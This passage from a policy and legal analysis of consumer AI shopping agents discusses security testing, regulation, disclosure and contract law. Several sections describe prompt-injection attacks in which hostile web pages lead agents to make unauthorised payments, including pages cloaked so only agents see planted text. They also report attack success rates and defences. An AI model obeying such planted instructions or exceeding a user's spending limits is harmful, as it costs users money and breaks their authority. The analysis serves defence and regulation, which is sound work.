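Other results are a reason to treat the low numbers with caution. The security company PromptArmor tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on models from every leading provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them.

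Earlier agents were far more vulnerable to attack. Without safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's first browser agent succeeded in 23.6% of 123 test cases in August 2025, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Later that year, Gray Swan's strongest attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reports that in a test of a Claude model from February 2026, the rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also states how many attempts the attacker had.

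### Case B in numbers

Suppose that 10 million people use agents and each agent encounters ten hostile pages a year, making 100 million attempted attacks. If one in 1,000 succeeds, there are 100,000 successful attacks a year, or about one for every hundred users. If each took $480, as in case B, users would lose $48 million. The number of hostile pages is a guess, but the example shows why an agent that resists 99.9% of attacks may still not be good enough.

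To show with 95% confidence that its agent's failure rate is below one in 1,000, a provider needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% after about 3,000 trials when *p* is 0.001. If the agent fails once, the provider needs about 4,750 trials in total. To show a rate below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

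A rule that required 3,000 trials without a failure would also reject many good agents. An agent that fails once in 5,000 attempts fails one-fifth as often as the standard allows, yet it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A fairer test would run more trials and allow a few failures, but it would cost more.

Anthropic's browser test contained 1,290 attack attempts, ten in each environment, and none succeeded with safeguards on. If the attempts were independent, this would rule out a success rate above about one in 430. But attempts in the same environment are not really independent, because an agent that resists once will probably resist again there. In the test where Opus 5 operated a computer, all the successful attacks came from one of the 14 scenarios. If each environment counts as a single trial, the browser result shows only that the agent would fail within ten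 attempts in fewer than about one in 43 such environments.

Even 30,000 clean trials would be evidence only about attacks like those in the test. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, published an experiment on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent. Anthropic also warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Anyone can sign up for a consumer agent and practise attacks on it, and a malicious page that succeeds may then work against every user whose agent reads it.

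### Required results and required precautions

A legislator can set a maximum failure rate or list precautions that every provider must take. Like strict liability, a maximum failure rate has the advantage of leaving engineering decisions to the provider.

Requiring a specific result works well for reliability. The law could require an agent to respect the user's stated price limit and cancellation terms in more than 99.9% of bookings. A tester could check this with a few thousand ordinary requests in a simulated shop, writing new requests each time so that the provider cannot simply train its agent on the old ones. Providers could comply in different ways, such as using a better model or adding a price check.

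A required test result is a much weaker standard for security, because attackers adapt and because the tests become too easy as models improve. Anthropic no longer uses an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored close to perfect for several releases, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for a similar reason. If a law set a maximum failure rate on a particular test, every new model would soon pass it. To keep the test difficult, a public body or its contractors would have to keep inventing attacks and keep them secret.

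Precautions avoid this problem because an inspector can check whether they exist without knowing how next year's attacks will work. Four precautions are plausible for an agent that spends money.

*Limited permissions*, such as a list of permitted payees, restrict what the agent can do even if an attack succeeds. Nannini and colleagues argue that ordinary software outside the generative model must enforce these limits, because text on a web page cannot cause that software to make an exception. However, the limits also block some tasks the user wanted done.

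*Confirmation before payment* gives the user a chance to stop an attack before money is lost. OpenAI's figures show its effect on errors, but not on attacks. When the older GPT-5.6 Sol was given a policy on when to ask the user, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, a reduction of about four-fifths. For GPT-6 Astra, they fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, little more than a third, and data leaks did not fall. The policy is a set of instructions that the model can fail to follow. A payment system that requires the user's fingerprint is stricter, although the user in case B might still approve the payment.

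*Separate handling of untrusted text* is meant to address the cause. One part of the agent reads the hotel's page and passes on only a price, a date and a cancellation rule, and the part that can pay never sees the page. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it, and has developed FIDES, a system that tracks where information came from and uses fixed rules to block actions. Such designs can make an agent less useful. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. The separation also doesn't detect false information in the right format, such as a false statement on the page that the cheap room has sold out.

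A *published update period* tells users how long the provider will keep fixing security flaws. It matters most for software on the user's own device, since a company that hosts an agent can update it for everyone at once.

The main objection to required precautions is that they may remain mandatory after they stop being useful. Asking for confirmation prevented most of the older OpenAI model's unauthorised transactions but far fewer of the newer model's, and every unnecessary question makes the agent less useful. Companies may also treat the list of precautions as complete. Both objections are good reasons to keep the list short and review it often. They are weaker against permission limits, which restrict the damage however good the attacker or the model becomes.

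### The UK's rules for connected devices

The UK already applies a short list of this kind to consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, televisions and smart speakers. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers have had to follow three rules:

- A device may not come with a default password that it shares with other devices or that an attacker could easily guess.
- The manufacturer must publish a contact for people who find security flaws and state when they can expect a reply.
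- The manufacturer must publish the minimum period for which the device will receive security updates.

Manufacturers declare their own compliance in a statement that accompanies the product. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules and can impose fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The government took the three rules from a voluntary code of 13 guidelines that it published in 2018. An inspector can check all three with little more than the device and the manufacturer's website, and none requires anyone to measure how often criminals break into cameras. The password rule removes a known weakness at very little cost. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying about 60 common combinations of factory usernames and passwords.

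The update rule is weaker than it seems because it sets no minimum update period. A manufacturer can comply by announcing a short period and keeping to it. Buyers benefit only if they compare update periods, which they may not do when choosing something like a doorbell.

Most of the evidence on compliance predates the law. Surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that fewer than 10% of manufacturers worldwide had a public procedure for reporting flaws in 2018, and about 27% in 2022. The rules were still voluntary in the UK during that period, although companies knew that legislation was coming. Nearly three-quarters still lacked something as cheap as a contact page four years after the government had recommended it, which is a good argument for making such duties compulsory. The law's effect on attacks is much harder to establish, because millions of older devices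 remain in use and criminals can attack British homes through insecure devices anywhere in the world.

These rules cover physical products, so they apply to a smart speaker but not to a shopping agent on a website. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary code for the security of AI systems, also with 13 principles, but it has not made the code binding on consumer agents. Standing permission to pay anyone is probably an agent's closest equivalent to a factory password. Both are convenient defaults that attackers can rely on, and a provider can remove this permission without first solving prompt injection.

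### Testing and security duties in the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires security tests only from providers of models above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. These providers must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses and documenting the results.

This resembles what case B needs but has a different purpose. The attacks must help to identify systemic risks, such as assistance with a biological weapon, and a stolen hotel payment is not a systemic risk. The separate duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure covers theft and sabotage of the model itself, so a provider could secure its servers perfectly and still sell a model that follows instructions from any web page.

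The voluntary code of practice makes the duties more concrete. Providers that sign it must generally bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Their safeguards must also withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, whereas the code requires extensive precautions. A company that already has a team testing its safeguards this way could add tests of prompt injection against shopping agents at modest extra cost, but nothing in Article 55 clearly requires it to.

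Article 15 fits case B better. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. An ordinary hotel agent is not high-risk, but the technical standard being drafted for this duty could still serve as a model for other agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft treats open-ended code execution as a risk. They add that security researchers published their main catalogues of threats to agents after the drafting cycle, so the draft does not yet reflect them. Detailed standards often lag in this way, and the delay helps attackers.

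### The Cyber Resilience Act and online services

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to a general security baseline, because it covers "products with digital elements", including stand-alone software, whether or not they are high-risk. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must assess the product's security risks, choose secure default settings, prevent unauthorised access, limit the ways an attacker can get in and reduce the damage if one does. It must fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. This goes well beyond the British rule, which only requires the manufacturer to announce how long it will provide updates.

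Whether the Act covers a shopping agent depends on how the provider delivers the agent. An agent that users install as an app or browser extension is a product. The Act also covers remote data processing that the product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or had it designed under its responsibility. This would usually include the provider's own servers. It is less clear whether the Act covers a foundation model that another company runs for thousands of customers, although the manufacturer must take care when it builds other companies' components into its product.

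An agent that exists only as a website is generally outside the Act. NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, covers some online services, but it sets requirements for the organisations that run them rather than for each product. Two agents with the same model, permissions and weaknesses could therefore be subject to different rules because one is an installed app and the other runs in a browser. This distinction is hard to defend for agents, though it makes sense for a smart lock, where insecure hardware may stay in a home for years. It also gives providers a small incentive to avoid installed software.

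The Act also forbids manufacturers to sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker could effectively use in practice. Prompt injection is a known weakness, and the test results show that attackers can exploit it, so a literal reading of the rule might keep almost every agent off the market. A court or regulator would more likely apply the rule to specific flaws that the manufacturer could have fixed. It would then judge the remaining weakness under the general duty to provide security appropriate to the risk, which still leaves open how much security is enough.

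Technical standards may be part of the answer. Nannini and colleagues list 17 product standards being prepared under the Act, including ones for browsers and operating systems. A browser standard that covered built-in agents could address the weakness the University of Washington researchers found. Agents in other apps would still need their own standard.

### NIST's work on agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, writes technical standards but cannot impose them on private companies. Its AI testing centre asked the public in January 2026 how to secure agents, and in February it launched an initiative on industry-led agent standards, open technical protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. In a related project, NIST is studying how an agent should prove which person or company it acts for and what it is allowed to do. NIST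 is also adapting its catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies already use, to AI systems, including agents.

Much of this work is meant for businesses and government agencies. A company whose agent reads its internal documents needs the same limits on permissions as a consumer whose agent reads hotel pages, but the company has a security department to set them. For consumers, the provider would have to set safe limits by default.

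Voluntary standards can acquire legal force. A buyer may require them in a contract, and a court may treat them as evidence of reasonable care. A 2018 Ohio law goes further by giving companies a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if they follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's. A similar defence for agent providers would reward precautions without requiring them, but it would give providers little incentive where losses are too small for anyone to sue.

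### Self-declaration, outside testing and certification

Whichever rules a legislator chooses, someone has to check whether an agent meets them. The provider can declare compliance itself, an outside laboratory can test the agent, or an accredited body can issue a certificate.

| Method | Who pays | What it catches | Burden on a small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The provider | Missing precautions, if the provider looks for them honestly | Low: paperwork and its own tests |
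| Outside testing | Usually the provider, sometimes a public body | Weaknesses that the provider overlooked or preferred not to find | A fixed fee, and another after each major change |
| Certification | The provider, including later audits | Much the same, plus poor working methods if the auditor examines them | High: fees, staff time and a delay before launch |

The UK's device rules rely on self-declaration, as does the Cyber Resilience Act for most products. Self-declaration suits precautions that anyone can verify later, such as a published contact or a limit on payees, because a false declaration is easy to expose. It is a poor way to report failure rates, since the provider chooses the test and can stop testing once the result is favourable. Gardhouse and colleagues raise a related concern that companies help to write the AI Act's standards and keep wide discretion over how to meet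 them, which could weaken the constraints on agents.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer may assess its own browser if it fully applies an official EU standard, but otherwise needs an outside body to do so. This gives companies a reason to follow the standard without forcing them to, but it depends on the standard being ready.

Outside testing is better at finding unknown weaknesses, as the Gray Swan competitions show, because the testers gain from breaking the agent. A laboratory that depends on the provider for its next contract has less incentive to find weaknesses. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the laboratory and charging the provider for the work.

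Certification adds a formal judgement and usually some follow-up, but it can be shallow. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, while PIP secretly filled implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the products, although they had to act on signs of a problem.

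Agents pose a further difficulty because their models may change several times a year. A certificate that an agent fails in fewer than one case in 1,000 describes a version that may be replaced within weeks, as case D illustrates. But a certificate that the payment software enforces a list of payees can stay valid when the model changes, because the list does not depend on the model's behaviour. Certification, too, therefore works better for precautions than for measured security.

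Outside testing costs small companies more per user than large ones. If a test costs $50,000, a provider with 10 million users pays half a cent per user, while a start-up with 5,000 users pays $10 per user, which might be more than it earns from each of them. A second test after a model update would double the bill. Yet the start-up's agent can lose as much of a single user's money as the larger company's can.

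Singapore's labelling scheme for connected devices offers one way to reduce the burden. Manufacturers mostly declare their own compliance for the lower two of its four levels, which cover basics such as passwords and updates, while independent laboratories test products for the upper two. Legislators could divide agents by what they can do. An agent that only proposes a hotel would need a declaration, while one that can pay unfamiliar recipients without asking the user would need an outside test. A start-up could then avoid the testing fee by limiting its agent's permissions, which would also limit what a fraudster could take.

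The model provider could also pay once to test the model's resistance to prompt injection and share the results with every company that builds on the model. The start-up would then have to test only its own permissions and payment checks, which does not require a specialist laboratory.

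## What providers should disclose, and to whom

A disclosure duty has to specify who will read the information and which decision it should help with. A start-up that relies on its model supplier's prompt-injection tests needs to see the results. A hotel guest would learn little from them, and a hotel deciding whether to let the agent log in needs different facts. Disclosures about consumer agents have four audiences.

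| Audience | Decision | Facts that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Whether to use the agent, how much to let it spend, whether to approve a purchase | What it can do without asking, how often it breaks the user's limits, whom to contact after a mistake |
| Developer who builds on the model | Which model to use, which safeguards to add, when to retest | Error and attack rates, known weaknesses, warning of changes |
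| Destination service | Whether to admit the agent and what to let it do | That the visitor is software, which company runs it, proof that the claim is genuine |
| Regulator and public | Whether to investigate a provider or change the rules | Comparable failure rates, test methods, numbers of users and complaints |

Providers should disclose some facts only to certain audiences. A regulator may need the exact wording of a successful attack, but fraudsters could copy it if the provider published it.

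### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50(1) of the AI Act says that providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Fadilpašić notes in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (2026) that the postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect it.

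A guest who opens an app sold as an AI travel agent already knows that it is AI, so this notice adds nothing to the New York booking. The rule does more for hotel staff, because a receptionist who takes the agent's call about a late arrival is a person dealing with an AI system. According to Conventus Law, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 said that if a provider cannot reliably tell whether its agent will interact with a person, the agent must disclose that it is AI wherever such contact is reasonably foreseeable. The draft also required agents to identify whoever they act for, according to Forkast. The final guidelines of July also contain wording directed at agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). But the Slovenian regulator AKOS lists actual interaction with a natural person among the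 conditions for the duty, and an agent that fills in a hotel's web form interacts only with another computer.

Article 50 has three more duties, covering AI-generated content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, divides them between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them. Providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking the content those systems generate, according to the European Commission (2026). A guest could not learn from these disclosures whether the agent books the right room.

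General consumer law is somewhat more useful. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, explains that traders in the EU must give consumers a postal address, phone number and email address, and that a chatbot cannot be the only way to contact a trader. Traders must also disclose the main factors behind a ranking of offers, but they do not have to publish an error rate.

The main duty to developers is in Article 53 of the AI Act, which requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build on the model. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, size, licence and input formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The annex does not list error rates or the success rates of prompt injection, the information that a start-up with a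 hotel agent needs most. Signatories of the voluntary code of practice also promise to answer a developer's request for further information, normally within 14 days. In case D, thousands of users could book the wrong room before the answer arrived. Article 53 also does not require providers to warn developers before an update.

Article 53 also lets the authorities request more detailed technical documentation, including evaluation results. The public gets only a summary of the content used for training. A novelist might learn from the summary whether a website that hosts their books was a major source, but it does not help a guest choose an agent. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

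California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires every developer it covers to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. These larger developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they measure and reduce catastrophic risk. They must review the framework every year and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

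New York's RAISE Act is not yet in effect. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk so narrowly that a developer can comply with it without publishing anything about unauthorised purchases. SB 53 therefore did not require OpenAI to publish the figures it released on them.

### What providers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the public can find out about 30 prominent agents. The researchers chose them from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose agents that were publicly available, could act with little supervision, and had either many users or an important developer. Twelve are chat applications, five are browser agents and 13 are tools for businesses. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public documents, websites and demonstrations, but did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks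 to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four agents.

Of the 1,350 entries, 227 were blank. Most of the gaps concerned safety, where 135 of 240 entries had no public information. Business tools were the worst, but even among chat and browser agents, the kinds that consumers are most likely to use, 66 of 136 safety entries were blank. The items most often missing were:

- a safety report on the agent itself and not just its model, which only four of the 30 had;
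- results of the company's own safety tests, missing for 25;
- information about testing by outsiders, missing for 23;
- whether the agent discloses by default that it is AI, undocumented for 21;
- how the agent behaves on other companies' websites, unclear for 16.

A blank entry means that the researchers found no public record of tests, though the company may still have run some. The index also describes agents at the end of 2025, before SB 53 and Article 50 applied. Still, disclosure varied widely among agents under the same laws. Anthropic's Claude Code had public information for all eight safety items, while Manus and Moonshot AI each had it for one.

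Model providers disclose unevenly too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The middle group, which included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) lists the assessed models, which include OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 and are now old.

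The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 the year before, but the researchers had since rewritten the indicators and added companies, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test. The difference between types of company is more informative. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing the resources used to build their models. A plausible reason is that business customers can refuse to sign a contract until they receive the documents, an option that people downloading an app don't have.

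A better score would not necessarily help that person, because a third of the indicators concern training data, computing power and similar matters, which are more useful to researchers and copyright holders. However, no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests whose results it reports. This affects agents directly, because a developer who picks a model for its high score on a booking test cannot tell whether the answers were in the model's training data.

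### Whether an agent must identify itself to a shop

When a browser requests a page, it sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. An agent provider can put the agent's name there, but anyone can copy the text. Publishing the internet addresses that the agent uses makes imitation harder. A cryptographic signature offers stronger protection. The provider signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents had published stable user-agent strings and addresses. Six presented themselves much like an ordinary Chrome browser, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

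Article 50 does not require any of this because it protects people, not websites. Amazon has tried to keep agents out by other legal means. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose built-in agent can shop on Amazon, after objecting that the agent did not identify itself. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge barred the agent from protected areas of Amazon's store, according to Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026).

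The Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction on 4 August, in the ruling that treats the user, not Perplexity, as the person who accesses Amazon's computers under the hacking statute. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical facts that decided the appeal. Comet runs on the user's computer. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges regarded the agent as merely a tool and worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary users (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

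On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In the district court, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers.

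The August ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. A footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service, so Amazon can still make identification a condition of shopping there. The reasoning also depends on where the software runs. ChatGPT Agent uses a browser on a hosted virtual computer, so a court might decide that OpenAI, not the user, accesses the sites the agent visits.

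Security is a good reason for agents to identify themselves. A shop that sees an unfamiliar computer log in to a customer's account cannot easily tell an honest agent from a thief with a stolen password. If the agent's requests carry a signature, the shop can admit the agent, limit what it may do and contact its provider when something goes wrong. Signatures might also help a hotel chain in case D notice that complaints about non-refundable rooms all came from bookings by one agent. Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse the day before filing the amended complaint. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords.

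A shop that can recognise agents can also exclude them for commercial reasons. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which has little to do with security. Perplexity argued on appeal that the ban was meant to stifle rivals in AI, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the judges thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

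The worry about higher prices is more speculative. Online shops can vary prices by type of visitor. *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak et al., 2014) found that Travelocity offered lower prices on some hotels to people searching from phones. A hotel might charge agents more because their users value convenience, or less because an agent can compare a hundred competitors in seconds. Identifying agents also creates a security risk. A fraudster who can recognise agents can show the planted text in case B only to them, and the page will look harmless to an inspector using an ordinary browser.

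A narrow duty to disclose would avoid some of these problems. The agent could browse public prices anonymously, as people do, and identify itself and its provider only when it logs in to an account or places an order. It would not reveal the user's spending limit. It could also check whether the price rose after it identified itself. The shop could still refuse the order, so legislators would have to decide separately when a refusal is legitimate. In comments added to McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman sees no easy answer, because website operators need the power to repel attacks but will claim more of it than they need.

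### Whether disclosure protects consumers

People rarely read the documents that companies publish for them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too soon to have read much of it. In an experiment for *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 people join an invented social network, and about 98% of them missed a clause in the terms that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

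Shortening privacy notices may not help users much. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Chilton showed respondents different versions of a privacy notice, then asked them intimate questions. Neither simpler wording nor a format like a warning label made much difference to what respondents understood or revealed.

When people see a fact can matter more than how it is worded. In 2015 the ticket marketplace StubHub showed some users the full price from the start and showed others the fees only at checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake et al., 2021) reports that users who saw the fees late spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to buy, although both groups knew the full price before they paid. An agent's approval screen also comes at the end, when the user has waited for the search and wants to be done, so it may stop fewer bad purchases than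 its contents would suggest.

Labels can also change what companies sell. Shangguan and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 60 studies of food labelling. Labels reduced people's energy intake by about 7%, whereas manufacturers cut the artificial trans fat in their products by about 64%. The trans fat figure rests on few studies, and manufacturers were under other pressure to remove trans fat. But it suggests that publishing error rates could improve hotel agents even if hardly any guests read them, because journalists, comparison sites and competitors would. Some intermediaries already help readers compare AI companies' reports on their models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, for example, turns these reports into trading cards.

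The evidence supports showing consumers a few facts they can compare, early enough to affect their choice. It undermines the claim that publishing a document protects them, and it gives no reason to accept a notice in place of a price check.

### When the reader is an agent

Most of this evidence concerns human readers. McDonald and Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American internet user would need about 201 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. An agent can read a policy in seconds. It could compare the cancellation terms of fifty hotels, or warn a user that a new travel app's terms allow it to change its service without notice. This is a strong reply to the sceptics where destination services write the terms, and it may be one of the main benefits of consumer agents.

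Using an agent to read disclosures works less well when they come from the agent's own provider. The user has to decide whether to trust the agent before relying on it to read anything, and an agent is poorly suited to evaluate its own maker's terms. A second agent from another company could read them, but few people will use one agent to vet another.

Careful reading cannot recover facts the provider left out. An agent that read every public document in the AI Agent Index would still find nothing for more than half of the safety entries. Attackers can also hide instructions in long documents, and a provider could write terms that a model tends to summarise favourably.

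Legislators could reduce these problems by requiring providers to disclose the main facts in a standard electronic form with fixed fields, such as "maximum payment without approval: $0". Software could then compare providers without interpreting their prose. Each field would have to mean the same thing for every provider, so someone would have to define the test behind each published error rate.

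### A one-page disclosure for the hotel agent

The page below is an illustration. The company, the product and all the figures are invented.

| Question | What the page would tell the guest |
|---|---|
| Who runs StayFinder? | Example Travel runs it, using another company's AI model. The model last changed on 14 November 2026. |
| What can it do without asking me? | It can search and compare hotels. It cannot pay until you approve the hotel, the total price and the cancellation terms. |
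| How often does it get things wrong? | In 5,000 test bookings, it chose a room that broke the guest's price limit or cancellation terms four times. An outside laboratory tested the current version. |
| Can a website trick it? | Yes. Two of 300 hostile test pages changed what it did. It can pay only hotels on our checked list. |
| Who pays for it? | You do, at $5 a month. Hotels pay us nothing. |
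| What does it see and keep? | It sees your request and the pages it opens, and we delete both after 90 days. It never sees your card number. |
| What does the hotel learn? | When you book, the hotel learns that an AI agent from Example Travel is acting for you. It does not learn your price limit. |
| What if it books the wrong room? | Phone or email us. A person will reply within two working days. |

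The page omits the model's size, training data and computing power because they would not help a guest decide whether to use StayFinder. It includes the date of the last model change mainly for case D, so that a guest whose agent suddenly behaves differently can see a possible reason. The error rate is the most valuable line, but also the easiest to manipulate if the provider chooses its own test.

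A false answer would be worse than none, because the guest might rely on it and take fewer precautions. Perplexity already faces a class action over whether a Comet setting meant to control access to users' browsing history works (Chen, 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*). An authority could check most of StayFinder's answers without access to the model. It could try to pay a hotel that is not on the list, inspect what the hotel receives, and phone the number on the page.

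## When an agent's purchase counts as the consumer's own

A disclosure page can list whom the guest should phone after a wrong booking, but it doesn't determine who pays for the mistake. That depends on three questions that people often treat as one: whether the contract with the hotel binds the guest, whether the guest authorised the payment as payment law defines the term, and who bears the loss after all parties have recovered what they can from each other.

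The answers can differ. A bank may have to refund a payment that the guest never authorised, while the hotel still has a valid contract and can demand its price. Or the guest may owe the hotel nothing but have no claim on the bank, because the bank carried out an instruction that appeared correct.

### Whether the booking binds the guest

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that a person uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew of their actions or read the terms. In their commentary, the drafters call the program a tool and say that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results. They had software with preset instructions in mind, but they foresaw programs that learn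 and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which also applies in New York, is more limited. Under it, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute doesn't define when an action is attributable, which is what a guest in case A would dispute.

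UETA lets an individual undo a transaction that resulted from their own error in dealing with another party's program, if the program offered no chance to correct the error and the individual reports it promptly and has taken no benefit from the transaction. This would help a guest who types 22 nights instead of 2 on a hotel website with no review page. It fits case A badly because the guest's own software made the error, not the guest, and the hotel's website worked properly.

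The general law of mistake helps only a little more. A court will often release a party from a contract if the other side knew, or should have known, that the first had made a mistake. But when two programs deal with each other, there may be no person who knew of the mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this problem in 2020, after a fault on the trading platform Quoine led programs to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer of the software that profited had known when writing it, and let the trades stand. A hotel that lists a room at $600 has even less reason to suspect a mistake, since some guests willingly pay that much.

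The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries may enact. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

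In case A the guest meets the first condition but not the second, because the hotel never saw the $250 limit. If the agent had sent the limit with the order, the hotel could not have justified accepting $600. But a hotel that knows a guest will pay up to $250 has little reason to offer a room at $190, so disclosing the limit would weaken the guest's bargaining position.

### When no human presses the button

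EU law adds a requirement that has no American counterpart. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, an online trader must make sure that the consumer, when placing the order, explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay. If the consumer orders by pressing a button, the button must say "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the trader doesn't comply, the contract does not bind the consumer.

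The EU's Court of Justice applied the rule strictly in a 2022 case. A man had reserved four double rooms in Germany through Booking.com by pressing a button marked "complete booking", and the hotel demanded €2,240 when he did not arrive. The court held that only the words on the button count, regardless of the rest of the page. The German judges therefore had to decide whether "booking" necessarily implies payment in everyday German.

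An agent that operates a browser can press the correct button, but Busch considers it unclear whether this counts as the consumer's acknowledgement or whether the consumer must still confirm separately. Other agents exchange structured messages with the shop's computer, so there is no button to press. Busch writes that compliance with rules about screens becomes "structurally impossible" for these agents.

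A court could resolve this in two ways, and both have drawbacks. If only a human can acknowledge the obligation, consumers are not bound by any fully automatic purchase in the EU. A guest could let the agent book, wait to see whether prices fall, and back out of the contract if they do. Hotels would respond by blocking agents. If the agent's acknowledgement counts as the guest's own, the rule no longer serves its purpose of making a person notice that they are about to spend money.

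A third reading seems better than both. The guest would give the acknowledgement earlier, when setting up the agent, and it would cover only purchases within the limits set then. A $600 booking by an agent with a $250 limit would not be covered, and the hotel would bear the risk unless it had checked. However, this reading conflicts with the directive's wording, which requires the acknowledgement when the consumer places the order.

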